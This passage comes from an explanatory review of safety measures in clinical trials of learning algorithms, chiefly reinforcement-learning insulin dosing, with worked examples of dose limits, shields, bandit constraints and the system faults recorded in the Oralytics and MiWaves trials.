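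Clinicians had given exactly the dose that GLUCOSE recommended only 27.3% of the time in the first test group and 20.3% in the second. If matches were independent from hour to hour, only about one of the 920 patients would have received the recommended dose in each of the first five hours. Matches probably cluster, for instance when a patient needs no insulin for several hours, but very few patients can have received the recommended doses all day.

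Desman and colleagues therefore used a method called fitted Q evaluation, which doesn't need patients who matched throughout. It learns a value *Q* for each dose *a* in each situation *s*, so that on average

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, π(*s*′)),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the patient's next situation, π(*s*′) is the dose the new policy would give then, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The method can combine one patient's first hour with another's second hour. But where clinicians rarely gave the dose π(*s*′), the value on the right is an extrapolation, and the equation carries any error in it back to earlier decisions.

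The policy's estimated advantage over clinicians was 1.29 reward points in the first test group and 0.39 in the second. Part of the drop may have occurred because the team trained 200 versions and kept the one with the best result in the first group, which favours a version that was lucky there. If 200 equally good policies had independent estimation errors, the highest estimate would be about 2.7 standard errors too high on average. Versions tested on the same patients share some of their error, so the real bias is probably smaller. The second group is a fairer test, although the team excluded 4,838 patients from the other hospitals because their records didn't give exact drug doses.

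The team also had two senior intensive-care doctors judge doses for 20 patients without knowing where each set came from. They rated GLUCOSE's doses as at least as safe as those of eight human clinicians. This is good evidence that its doses looked sensible, but weaker evidence about the cases where GLUCOSE and ordinary practice differed most. In the first test group, blood sugar in those cases averaged 142 mg/dL, and clinicians had given 5.9 units where GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. We can't tell from the records what the smaller dose would have done to the same patients. Desman and colleagues call for silent running and then a clinical trial.

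### Silent running

In silent running, the algorithm receives live data and makes recommendations that nobody acts on. This can expose problems that don't appear in tidy historical data, such as a laboratory result that arrives an hour late or a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms. Staff can also review a strange recommendation while the patient is still in front of them. RL-DITR went through a similar check before its trial.

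Silent running, in which clinicians still choose the doses, can't show whether a dose the algorithm recommended would have worked. It is also a poor test of an algorithm that learns online, because all the results it is trained on come from the clinicians' choices. Once the algorithm takes over, it learns from the results of its own choices, and any feedback loop between its choices and its learning appears for the first time.

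### From the hospital to the home

The FDA's 2012 guidance recommends testing closed-loop insulin systems in stages, normally in adults before children. The first few participants use the system briefly in a hospital or research centre, where a medical team can step in before blood sugar becomes dangerous. The next studies can take place in a hotel or at a diabetes camp, where people eat and move more normally with staff on site. Monitoring then decreases until participants use the finished system at home, and the agency recommends comparing them with a control group.

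Rare harms are unlikely to appear on their own in small early studies, so much of the value of these studies comes from provoking failures. The guidance suggests entering false sensor readings by hand, including readings that rise while the true glucose level falls, and checking the result against laboratory blood tests. Before supervision decreases, the developer should show that the system can detect and compensate for sensor errors. Later studies add hard exercise and missed meals, and run long enough to include replacing the sensor and the insulin reservoir.

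### What evidence should allow a trial to move up a stage?

The FDA asks developers to set their success criteria before each early study and to move on when the system adequately controls all "known or reasonably expected hazards". It sets no minimum number of participants. That flexibility makes sense for devices that differ widely, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of people who want the trial to continue.

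Injury counts are a poor basis for reducing supervision, because supervision prevents injuries. Suppose 20 people use a system in hospital and none has severe low blood sugar, but nurses have to give three of them sugar to prevent it. For a decision about home use, those three rescues should count as failures, which gives a failure rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. Doses that a doctor rejects should also count as failures if the next stage would remove the doctor.

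The evidence should also come from conditions like those of the next stage. Good results with hospital meals support another hospital study, but they provide little evidence that the algorithm is safe for a participant who drinks alcohol at home and falls asleep. If developers change the algorithm between stages, they need to show that the earlier results still apply.

### Can a policy that keeps learning count as tested?

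Test results apply only to the version of the policy that was tested. If the algorithm later updates itself, participants get a policy that has passed none of the test stages. Manufacturers face a similar problem when they change the software of an approved device, but they know what they changed, whereas investigators may not know how an update has altered the policy.

Under the FDA's 2012 guidance, a developer may adjust certain settings during a trial without notifying the agency, provided that the application declared a minimum and maximum for each one and the developer checked that values in that range don't lead to unsafe doses. A full check covers every combination of the settings' minimum, maximum and typical starting values. That means 27 combinations for three settings and 59,049 for ten, which a computer can still run through. The check could miss a dangerous combination that lies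 between the tested values, but it covers policies that the algorithm hasn't yet learned.

This approach suits systems like the one Kobayati and colleagues tested, which adjusted a few dose settings each week. It doesn't work for large neural networks. The main layers of GLUCOSE's network have more than 500,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could test every combination of their values if a network like that kept learning during a trial.

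Another approach is to test the learning procedure by simulating whole trials under many assumptions, as the Oralytics team did. This is probably enough for toothbrushing. For insulin, the test would depend on how accurately the simulator represents the unusual patients and faulty data most likely to make the algorithm choose badly.

A team can also test each new policy before anyone receives it, by running it first on a fixed set of difficult cases and then on live data without acting on its choices. There is time for this if the policy updates weekly, but not if it updates after every dose. So a policy that keeps learning can count as tested if it stays within a range the developers have already checked, or if every update passes the tests before it takes effect. An algorithm that can change its dosing freely after every dose meets neither condition.

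## How is the algorithm kept from choosing a dangerous intervention?

Tests before a trial can't cover every policy an algorithm might learn, so designers also restrict its choices while it runs. Some restrictions apply to every choice. Others only discourage bad choices or limit the average harm they cause, so a participant can be badly hurt even when the algorithm stays within them.

### Removing options

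The most direct method is to remove an option whenever a participant's condition makes it dangerous. Trella and colleagues advise this for trials where the algorithm's choices can have side effects, such as giving a drug. The designers write rules that reduce the full option set, *O*, to a smaller set, *O*(*s*), based on the participant's current state, *s*. The policy must give zero probability to every option outside *O*(*s*). For example, an insulin controller might choose among no extra insulin, half a unit and two units, and a rule might leave only the first option when blood sugar is below 80 mg/dL.

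A rule that excludes an option guarantees that the algorithm never chooses it, whatever the algorithm has learned. The rule works from the first decision point, before the algorithm has any data. But it protects people only from dangers that the designers thought of, and only if the data describe the participant correctly. A rule against giving insulin when glucose is below 80 mg/dL doesn't help someone whose sensor reads 120 when their true level is 65.

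The weakest intervention can be the dangerous one. In the PowerED opioid trial, when patients stopped answering calls, this did not make the algorithm more likely to offer them a counsellor. A rule could have removed the recorded calls after two weeks of unanswered calls and left only the live call. That would have taken more of the counsellors' time, but it would have worked even if the algorithm never learned that not answering can be a bad sign.

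Designers need a list of options before they can remove any, so the method doesn't suit chatbots, whose possible replies nobody can list in advance.

### A hard limit on insulin

An insulin pump can deliver almost any dose, so designers usually set a maximum. The maximum has to account for active insulin, which is insulin from earlier doses that is still working. Otherwise, several doses that each look reasonable can add up to a dangerous amount.

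Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues (2022), in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy*, describe a limit of this kind. Their controller plans doses with a mathematical model and doesn't use a learned policy, but the same limit could restrict either. Every five minutes, the controller calculates the most insulin it may give on top of the person's usual background supply:

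max( 0, (*G* − *G*₀) / *F* − *I* ).

Here *G* is the current glucose level, *G*₀ is the target, *F* is how much one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose, and *I* is the active insulin.

Suppose someone's glucose is 200 mg/dL and their target is 110. One unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 45, and 1.5 units from earlier doses are still active. They need two units in total to reach the target, so the limit allows at most 0.5 more. A learned policy that ignored the active insulin might propose two units. The person would then have 3.5 units active, enough to lower their glucose by 157.5, to a dangerous 42.5 mg/dL. The limit cuts the dose to 0.5 units, and their glucose should settle at 110.

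The limit caps the dose but cannot guarantee the resulting glucose level, because it depends on the sensor reading, the estimate of the person's response to insulin and the record of earlier doses. The next table shows what happens in the same example if one of these is wrong. It does not account for food or the body's own defences against low glucose.

| What is wrong | Glucose after the permitted half unit | Glucose with no extra dose |
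|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 110 | 132.5 |
| The sensor reads 200, but the true level is 140 | 50 | 72.5 |
| One unit lowers glucose by 70, not 45 | 60 | 95 |
| 2.5 units are active, not 1.5 | 65 | 87.5 |

In each of the three faulty cases, the software stays within its limit, but the half unit still lowers the person's blood sugar from an acceptable level to a low one (below 70 mg/dL).

Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues (2022), in *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, point out that a patient's response to insulin changes constantly, and argue that the restriction should adapt. Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, describe rules that adjust the maximum active insulin in real time, with different strategies for fasting and for the hours after a meal. An adaptive limit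 should fit the patient better, but bad data can then loosen the limit as well as raise the dose. Designers can reduce this risk by adding a maximum that does not depend on measurements.

*AIDCare* (2026), a prototype diabetes app, includes a fixed maximum in its formula for mealtime doses:

dose = min( *D*, max( 0, *carbohydrate* / *R* + (*G* − *G*₀) / *F* − *I* ) ).

*D* is the maximum dose, and *R* is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers. Only clinicians can change *R* and *F*, and the app serves as a calculator under their supervision.

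The fixed maximum can limit an overdose caused by a wrong input to the formula. The app estimates carbohydrate from a photo of the meal and asks the patient to confirm the figure. Suppose a patient needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, and the app mistakes a 60-gram meal for 160 grams. If the patient doesn't notice, the meal dose rises from six units to 16. A maximum of ten would block six of the ten extra units, but the other four could lower the glucose of the person in the earlier example by 180 mg/dL. A lower maximum would block more of the extra insulin but would give people too little for large meals.

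Clinical judgement also determines how strict a limit is. Doctors aim for lower glucose during pregnancy, so Ozaslan and colleagues reduced *G*₀ from 110 to 90 when adapting their controller for pregnant patients. In the example above, that would nearly double the permitted dose, from 0.5 units to 0.94. They also assumed that mealtime insulin stops working after three hours instead of four, which relaxes the limit sooner. With these and other changes, simulated patients spent 80.8% of their time in the target range for pregnancy, up from 70.6%. But in a test with patients who started with low glucose and were unusually sensitive to insulin, time below 63 mg/dL rose from 4.0% to 6.8%.

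Some clinicians who use brain stimulation want similar limits. For *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland. Nine saw little value in knowing the technical details of the algorithm. Seven stressed clearly defined safety boundaries, and several said that any system that adjusts stimulation by itself must have hard limits. These opinions don't show that such limits work. Two clinicians also said that doctors often find the settings for some devices by trial and error, so a patient's safe range may not be known when the limits have to be set.

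### Penalties in the reward

Designers can also leave an option available and make it less attractive. In Oralytics, as Trella and colleagues describe it, the reward was the brushing score minus a cost for frequent prompts:

*R* = *Q* − *C*.

The cost *C* was zero if the algorithm didn't send a prompt. If it did, the cost was

*C* = 80 × [*B* > 111 and *P* > 0.5] + 40 × [*P* > 0.8].

Each bracket equals one if the statement inside it is true and zero if it is false. *B* is an average of the participant's last 14 brushing scores, and *P* is roughly the share of the last 14 decision points at which they got a prompt. Both give more weight to recent events. If the participant was brushing well, the penalty for a prompt was 80 points once they had received prompts more than half the time, rising to 120 above 80% of the time. If they were brushing poorly and had received prompts more than 80%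 of the time, the penalty was 40 points.

The team had little evidence for these numbers. They first set both penalties at 100. Then they found that pilot participants brushed longer when they had recently received more prompts, which suggested that no penalty was needed. But the pilot had only nine participants, and its data also implied that sending a prompt made people brush worse, which the team considered nonsensical. They compromised by lowering the penalties to values that still did well in simulation.

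The algorithm will still choose an intervention that carries a penalty if the estimated gain is larger, as with the deduction for a fatal overdose discussed earlier. Suppose a poor brusher has received a prompt at almost every recent decision point, so another would deduct 40 points. If the algorithm estimates that the prompt will add 50 seconds of brushing, sending it still yields a higher expected score.

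Unless the algorithm's starting assumptions already include the penalty, it has to learn the penalty by making the choices that the penalty is meant to discourage. Even then, it may learn the penalty imperfectly. The Oralytics algorithm used a linear model, which can only approximate a penalty that jumps at 0.5 and 0.8.

Some methods cap the total harm a policy is expected to cause and automatically adjust the penalty for harm during training until the policy meets the cap. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms designed to respect such a cap on simulated people with diabetes. They trained each policy on one virtual patient, then used it to treat nine others of the same age group and diabetes type. With seven of the eight algorithms, the training patients spent 83% to 89% of their time in the target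 range, while the new patients spent 74% to 78%. With the eighth, all patients spent less than 40% of their time in range.

This is a harsh test because it uses policies trained on a single patient, and policies trained on more people would probably lose less. But a limit on the average harm in one group can fail to protect a patient who differs from that group.

### Bounds on probabilities

The Oralytics algorithm turned its estimate of a prompt's benefit into a probability with this function:

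ρ(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 5*e*^(−0.515*x*)),

where *x* is the estimated effect of a prompt on the reward. Because the estimate was uncertain, the algorithm averaged ρ over the effects that its data supported. If it were certain that a prompt had no effect, it would send one with a probability of 0.3. An effect of five points would give 0.63, and an effect of ten would give 0.78. However good or bad a prompt looks, the probability stays between 0.2 and 0.8.

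These bounds also limited the effect of the penalties. Even when a prompt carried a 120-point penalty, the algorithm had to send it at least 20% of the time. A participant who brushed perfectly and was tired of the messages could still expect at least 28 prompts over the 140 decision points.

The team accepted this because the bounds help researchers analyse the trial afterwards. As in off-policy evaluation, researchers usually give more weight to the results of less likely choices. If an option has a probability of 0.2, each of its results counts five times. At 0.01, each counts 100 times, and a few unusual moments can dominate the analysis. If the probability is zero, the option produces no results to analyse. A minimum probability also lets the algorithm detect when an option that used to fail starts to work.

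Aboutalebi, Precup and Schuster (2019), in *Learning Modular Safe Policies in the Bandit Setting*, show how an algorithm can miss the better treatment if it doesn't have to try each one a minimum number of times. In their example, one treatment always scores 0.4, and another scores anywhere from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. An algorithm that tries each once has a 40% chance of getting a result below 0.4 from the second treatment, and it may then never try that treatment again. Their algorithm avoids this by trying every option at least log(*t*) times in *t* decisions, or about seven times in 1,000. But if the second treatment were dangerous, the algorithm would have to keep assigning it to people as the trial grew.

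### Remove first, then randomise

Keeping every option's probability above zero improves the statistics, but it is wrong when one of the options is dangerous at that moment. If the two-unit insulin dose has a minimum probability of 10%, an average of at least one in ten people who would have a seizure from it will get it. Designers therefore need to remove the dangerous options before randomising among the rest.

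Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 5% to no extra insulin, 15% to half a unit and 80% to two units. A rule excludes the two-unit dose because too much insulin is already active. The remaining probabilities add up to 20%, so dividing each by 0.2 gives 25% for no extra insulin and 75% for half a unit. Both are above the 10% minimum, so the algorithm can choose randomly between them using these probabilities.

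Doing this in the opposite order can protect the patient but distort the results. If the algorithm draws a dose first and a safety rule then replaces every two-unit dose with no insulin, the true probability of no insulin is 85%. If the trial's records still show 5%, researchers will weight each no-insulin result by 20 instead of about 1.2, and may reach the wrong conclusion about which dose is better.

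Recording the wrong dose is even more dangerous. Suppose the algorithm proposes two units, a hard limit cuts the dose to half a unit, and the patient does well. If the software records two units, the algorithm will learn that two units are safe in this situation. It will then propose them more often, and the hard limit will be the only thing preventing an overdose. The algorithm should learn from the dose the patient received.

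When a safety rule leaves only one option, the algorithm can't randomise, so data from that moment can't help compare the options. The trial therefore can't show whether the rule was stricter than necessary. This limitation is acceptable when the rule blocks a dose that might cause a seizure.

### Limits on the average

Researchers call a learning problem a bandit, after the slot machine, if an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options and sees only the result of the one it chose. Wu and colleagues introduced a cautious version in *Conservative Bandits* (2016). It compares the algorithm with a known baseline, such as usual care, and limits how much reward the algorithm may lose while it learns. After every decision *t*, the total must satisfy

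μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(*t*) ≥ (1 − α) × *t* × μ₀,

where μ(*i*) is the average reward of the option chosen at decision *i*, μ₀ is the average reward of the baseline, and α is the share that the trial is willing to lose. The algorithm keeps a pessimistic estimate of its total. It tries something new only if the total would stay high enough even if the new option did as badly as the data allow. Otherwise, it uses the baseline. The guarantee holds with high probability if the team knows how well the baseline performs.

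The rule protects the total but not each person, so good results from earlier participants let the algorithm take risks with later ones. Suppose usual care earns ten points per decision and α is 10%. After 100 decisions on usual care, the total is 1,000 and the rule requires only 900. The algorithm could then make 11 choices that earn nothing, because the total would still be 1,000 and the rule would require 999. If zero points means a severe low, 11 people could each have one, or one person could have 11, without breaking the guarantee.

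Applying the rule to each person separately would keep participants from bearing one another's risks. But a run of good days could still allow one very bad choice.

Aboutalebi and colleagues have the algorithm maximise the average of a treatment's worst results instead of the average of all its results. Suppose treatment A always scores 0.6, while treatment B scores 0.7 for nine people in ten and zero for the tenth. B has the higher overall average, 0.63, so an ordinary algorithm will come to choose it. An algorithm that maximises the average of the worst tenth of results will choose A, because that average is 0.6 for A and zero for B. Another approach is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the overall average, but they note that this penalises unusually good results as much as bad ones.

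These measures can steer an algorithm away from treatments that occasionally do great harm. They don't identify the one person in ten whom B will hurt, and the algorithm still has to give B to some people before it can detect the risk.

### Overdose control

Early cancer drug trials often look for the highest tolerable dose, commonly defined as one that causes severe side effects in no more than about a third of patients. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed escalation with overdose control in *Cancer Phase I Clinical Trials* (1998). The method allows a dose only if, given the results so far, the probability that it exceeds the highest tolerable dose is below a set limit, often 25%.

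In an invented example, a team is sure that 10 mg is tolerable and wants to know whether patients can take 20 or 30 mg. From earlier evidence, they estimate a 20% chance that the highest tolerable dose is 10 mg, a 30% chance that it is 20 mg, and a 50% chance that it is 30 mg. There is therefore a 20% chance that 20 mg is too high and a 50% chance (20% + 30%) that 30 mg is too high, so the trial may use 20 mg but not 30 mg.

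The team gives 20 mg to three patients. They assume that this dose would cause severe side effects in 60% of people if the tolerable dose is 10 mg, in 30% if it is 20 mg, and in 10% if it is 30 mg. Bayes' rule then gives these updated probabilities:

| Patients with severe side effects | Chance that 20 mg is too high | Chance that 30 mg is too high | Highest dose allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 24% | 30 mg |
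| One of three | 18% | 61% | 20 mg |
| Two of three | 55% | 91% | 10 mg |

Unlike Thompson sampling, overdose control avoids a high dose that it knows little about until results from lower ones make it look safe enough.

The calculation depends heavily on its starting assumptions. If the team had begun with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, then after three patients without side effects, the chance that 30 mg is too high would still be 34%, and the dose would stay off limits. The calculation also counts only side effects that have already appeared, so it would miss delayed harm like that in the Rennes drug trial. It usually treats patients as alike, although a dose that most people tolerate may be too much for someone with poor kidney function.

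A 25% chance of exceeding the tolerable dose may be reasonable for people with advanced cancer who have few other treatments. It would be far too high for people taking insulin, who already have doses that work.

### Learned policies checked by separate rules

In several recent designs, a learned policy proposes an intervention and a separate safety layer then checks it. Aboze and Owobowale (2026), in *Learning to Intervene*, recommend this for just-in-time adaptive interventions, including programmes for smoking, exercise and mood. The safety layer's rules are open to audit, so staff can see why the system delivered or rejected an intervention. They acknowledge limits to what rules alone can guarantee, and nobody has yet tested their framework.

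Three designs for insulin have been tested, but only on simulated patients. Kwon and colleagues built a "shield" that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to each of the policy's leading proposals. It penalizes any dose predicted to take glucose below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the threshold for low blood sugar. They prove that if, for example, the prediction is too high by more than 10 mg/dL at most 1% of the time, a dose that passes the check will keep glucose at or above 70 at least 99% of the time. For a controller that chooses a dose every five minutes, a 1% failure rate would allow almost three failures a day, although in practice they would probably cluster.

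The shield also lowers the probability of a dangerous dose without reducing it to zero. Suppose a policy gives a dangerous dose a 90% probability and a safe one 10%, and the shield divides the weight of the dangerous dose by 150. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the patient would still have almost a 6% chance of getting the dangerous dose. Setting its weight to zero would prevent this, provided that a safe option remained.

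Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the shield stops checking predictions and leaves decisions to the policy, even though part of that range is already low. Kwon and colleagues chose this because small prediction errors near the boundary made the shield recommend sugar repeatedly. Below 60, the shield blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrates.

Despite these gaps, the shield usually helped. In simulated type 1 diabetes, it raised time in range by three to eight percentage points for six of the eight algorithms and barely changed it for the other two. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It gave large corrective doses when glucose was high, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which pushed it up again. Rules that can only reduce a dose would not have caused those overshoots.

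*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* simulates 30 dose sequences over the next half hour and rejects any predicted to take glucose too low or too high. This filter starts only once the typical prediction error has fallen below 15 mg/dL, so the policy explores without it when it has learned least. That would be dangerous in a patient, though not in a simulator. The paper gives the lower cut-off as both 70 and 54 mg/dL. If it is 54, the filter could accept a sequence predicted to lower glucose to 55, and a typical prediction error could mean a true level of 40.

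If the filter rejects every sequence, a backup formula adjusts the policy's dose. It comes from a controller that Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) describe in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*. The formula multiplies the dose by

(*G* / 112.5) × (*G* / *G*′)²,

where *G* is the current glucose reading and *G*′ is the one before it. If glucose has risen from 190 to 200, this safety step nearly doubles the dose. It takes no account of active insulin, so it would do the same for the person in the earlier example, who could take only half a unit.

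The controller that Zhao and colleagues tested stops insulin when glucose falls below 80 mg/dL. None of its 30 virtual patients had a severe low in ten simulated days. The largest dose the controller chose was 0.52 units, although the simulated pump allowed up to 30. A hard limit not far above 0.52 units would have made little difference in these tests, and would have protected patients if the policy had chosen larger doses.

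Training the controller took more than 4,000 simulated days for each patient. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training on a real patient could take over a decade, with treatment failures too frequent to tolerate. A trial would therefore have to start with a policy trained elsewhere, which might not suit the participant.

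## What happens to participants when the system fails during a trial?

Limits on an algorithm's choices protect participants only while the software works and each choice reaches the right person. The Oralytics and MiWaves teams have published detailed records of their system failures. Some participants got no prompts, some got prompts at random, and one got the option meant for somebody else. Both trials used mild prompts, so these faults probably did little harm, but the same faults in an insulin trial could put people in hospital.

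Participants in these trials depend on several connected programs. In Oralytics, the toothbrush sent its data through a dock to a company's servers. A central program called the backend controller collected the data, made them available to the algorithm, and delivered the algorithm's choices to the participant's phone. Any of these steps can fail even when the algorithm works correctly.

### Red, yellow and green faults

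Trella and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm fidelity" in 2024. An algorithm that learns during a trial has fidelity if it keeps participants safe and the data useful for later analysis. The term covers only problems that the algorithm causes or controls. The team maintains fidelity by listing possible faults before the trial, sorting them into three levels of severity and setting up automatic alerts.

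| Level | What the fault does | Examples | Who learns of it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Harms participants' experience or the scientific value of the data | Far too many or too few prompts; a database that fails to save data | The algorithm's developers by email, and trial staff | Fix it at once and confirm that the fix works |
| Yellow | Stops the algorithm from learning or choosing as designed | Missing or garbled sensor data; a crash of the algorithm | The same people | A fallback takes over, and the developers have more time for repairs |
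| Green | Could mislead later analysis if nobody records it | A restart that nobody has written down | The data analyst, from the written record | Document it |

Oralytics staff looked at a dashboard every day. MiWaves staff checked their email every day for alerts and received a daily summary of the past week's choices. Daily checks are frequent enough for reminders, but an insulin overdose can kill within hours. In an insulin trial, an alert would have to reach the participant and a clinician within minutes, and neither normally receives alerts under this scheme.

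A good fallback can downgrade a red fault to yellow, because the repair is less urgent if participants still get a reasonable intervention when the algorithm crashes. But Trella and colleagues point out that sometimes there is no obvious fallback, for example when the database has failed to record data, and that other problems, such as a week of excessive prompts, become visible only afterwards. The downgrade is also justified only if the fallback is harmless, which is much more likely for toothbrushing prompts than for drugs.

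### The fallbacks in Oralytics and MiWaves

Every morning, the Oralytics algorithm scheduled prompts for the rest of each participant's time in the trial, and the app stored the schedule. The algorithm used current information to choose that day's prompts. For the rest of the schedule's first two weeks, it used the current policy with the participant's latest brushing average, and assumed that the participant had not opened the app. After those two weeks, each possible prompt had a 50% chance of being scheduled.

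If the app lost contact with the backend controller, it followed the most recent stored schedule. If the algorithm couldn't produce a schedule, the system made each decision about a prompt at random, with 50/50 odds. The system saved garbled or late data but left them out of the weekly update.

MiWaves enrolled 122 people aged 18 to 25 who used cannabis regularly. Its algorithm chose twice a day for 30 days whether to send each of them a prompt. If the algorithm failed to make a choice, the backend controller chose at random, with a 50% chance of sending a prompt, rather than following a stored schedule. If the algorithm couldn't complete its daily update, it kept using the last working policy.

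The designs differed because the teams expected different failures. Oralytics relied on another company for its brushing data, and separate teams had built its app and controller, so communication problems were likely. The MiWaves team controlled its whole data pipeline and could put the fallback in one place.

For these trials, a 50/50 choice of whether to send a prompt was a sensible fallback. Both algorithms normally sent prompts with a probability between 20% and 80%, so participants would hardly have noticed the difference. Researchers also know the probability of each choice, so they can use the data afterwards.

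Falling back to the last working policy protects participants when an update fails, but not when an update runs successfully on misleading data. Trella and colleagues classify a learning problem as a yellow alert only if it is a technical failure, such as malformed data, which excludes problems such as bad starting assumptions or a change in the population. An algorithm that ran without errors while learning something harmful would therefore not trigger a yellow alert, and it would trigger a red one only if it also sent far too many or too few prompts.

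### What went wrong

The Oralytics team recorded 15 yellow faults and no red ones. The MiWaves team recorded three red faults, all involving a shortage of computer memory. Both teams also counted how often the fallbacks took over:

| Trial | Fault | Times | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | Unreadable data | 8 | 8 | Left the data out of the update |
| Oralytics | Failure to choose an option | 3 | 7 | 50/50 choice |
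| Oralytics | Algorithm unavailable | 4 | 94 | Stored schedule |
| MiWaves | Failure to choose an option | 2 | 37 | 50/50 choice |

Oralytics had only 79 participants, so the figure of 94 must count some people more than once. The counts also don't fully match the written account. Trella and colleagues describe two crashes of the Oralytics algorithm, where the counts list four, and three faults that triggered fallbacks in MiWaves, where the counts list two.

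Some of the faults appeared because the trial had grown. As more people joined Oralytics, the algorithm exceeded the controller's limit on requests per minute, and the controller began to return empty responses. The developers fixed this by making the requests more efficient. The team had tested the system on its own staff and then on a small pilot group, but such small tests are unlikely to reveal a fault that depends on the number of participants.

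The Oralytics algorithm lost its connection to its database three other times. The developers restarted the database each time but did not find the cause.

**Blank schedules.** Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed on the dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the backend controller had not waited long enough to receive everyone's schedule and had sent blank ones to some participants. The stored schedules did not protect these participants because the fault was in delivering the schedules. The controller's developers fixed it on the next business day.

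Trella and colleagues classed this failure as green, the level for problems that only need documenting, because the fault was outside the algorithm. For the participants, the effect was the same as if the algorithm had wrongly chosen to send nothing. A severity scale meant to protect participants should rate failures by their effect on them, whichever program is at fault.

Twice during MiWaves, the cloud computer ran short of memory. The backend controller malfunctioned, and the algorithm and its database crashed. In *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) explain that the algorithm and the controller shared one machine, and nothing stopped one from using up the memory the other needed. They recommend running each program in its own container with reserved memory.

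This arrangement also made the fallback unreliable. The controller was supposed to make a 50/50 choice if the algorithm failed, but the same memory shortage could also disable the controller. The Oralytics schedule was safer in this respect because it was already on the participant's phone. After the two incidents, the MiWaves team added memory and an automatic warning. The warning later went off once, and the team added more memory in response.

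One crash happened during a daily policy update. Because the system had not marked the update as complete, it went back to the previous policy after restarting. The next day's update succeeded. Without that safeguard, the algorithm might have used a half-finished policy.

The MiWaves trial recruited through social media and used identity checks to screen out fraudulent applicants. On the first day, staff discovered that some had passed the checks and removed them. The system had no way to update the algorithm after removals, so the algorithm's list of active participants became inaccurate, and one participant received the option chosen for another. Within a day, the developers added a check on who was active and restarted the algorithm.

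The team classed this fault as yellow, although Trella and colleagues list failure to recognise that someone has left the trial as a possible cause of red faults. MiWaves had 66 yellow checks, ranging from invalid login details to missing answers about cannabis use. None directly tested whether an option had reached the intended person.

If a participant in the MiWaves trial travelled to another time zone and missed a self-report, the controller could skip that decision point. Every later choice the algorithm made for that person then used the wrong time of day, morning instead of evening or the reverse. The developers fixed the fault within two business days. Ghosh and colleagues report that they gave the repaired algorithm a new version number and recorded when it took over. A team can repair a fault mid-trial without making the data useless, as long as it records which version made each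 choice.

### How much do the clean red checks prove?

Neither team detected a red fault in the algorithm's own choices, such as an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside the permitted range. Oralytics staff looked for these problems by hand, while MiWaves checked for them automatically.

The Oralytics check flagged participants only after seven days with either no prompts or a prompt at every decision point. Someone with a blank schedule could therefore go almost a week without being flagged. The team found that fault sooner only because staff were watching the dashboard.

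The MiWaves check was stricter, which makes its silence puzzling. It was supposed to trigger a red alert if a participant received a prompt at more than 80% of the past week's decision points, or received none at more than 80% of them. With 14 decision points a week, at least 12 choices would have to go the same way. If every choice were a coin toss, that would happen in

2 × (91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 1.3%

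of weeks. For 122 participants with four full weeks each, chance alone should have triggered about six alerts. An algorithm that strongly favoured one option would have triggered many more. The check may have worked differently from its published description, or staff may have dismissed alerts that they put down to chance. Either way, the absence of red alerts is weaker evidence than it seems that the algorithm's choices were sound, and it applies only to prompts.

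### The same faults with a stronger intervention

Ghosh and colleagues warn that system failures can harm participants, particularly when the algorithm delivers interventions that significantly affect body or behaviour. The faults in Oralytics and MiWaves show how this could happen.

A random choice would be indefensible for a drug. The person in the earlier insulin example, with a glucose level of 200 mg/dL and 1.5 units of insulin still active, could safely take only another half unit. A coin toss between no insulin and two units would give that person a dangerous overdose half the time, and would leave someone who needed the two units without insulin just as often. In MiWaves, the 50/50 fallback affected 37 participants. If one option had been dangerous for all of them, a single random choice per person would have given it to 18 or 19 of them on average.

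Removing the dangerous option before randomisation would help, but the rule that removes it needs current information about the participant, which may be missing when the sensor or connection has failed. A stored schedule also relies on information that may be out of date. A plan for toothbrushing prompts can still be reasonable a week later, but an insulin dose planned at breakfast may be wrong by lunchtime.

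Swapping two participants is harmless if one of them gets an unnecessary message about cannabis. But suppose one person needs four units of insulin for a meal and another needs 12. If a system swaps their doses, the first person gets eight units too many and the second gets eight too few. If each unit lowers the first person's glucose by 45 mg/dL, the extra insulin is enough to lower it by 360 mg/dL, which could kill them.

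A hard limit would catch this overdose only if it used the first person's data. If the system has swapped the two people's records as well as their doses, 12 units will pass the limit because that dose is right for the other person. A separate check on the pump could reject any dose that doesn't carry the right participant's identity and a recent timestamp. Screening applicants more carefully would not solve the problem, because participants withdraw from almost every trial and the list of active participants then has to change.

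A phone with a blank schedule behaves as if the algorithm had chosen to send nothing. But an insulin system has to distinguish a deliberate dose of zero from a missing decision, because a missing decision should trigger an alarm and a fallback.

Repairs in the two trials typically took a day or two, which is quick for a reminder app. A person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis in that time, so the fallback has to keep participants safe until somebody finds and fixes the fault.

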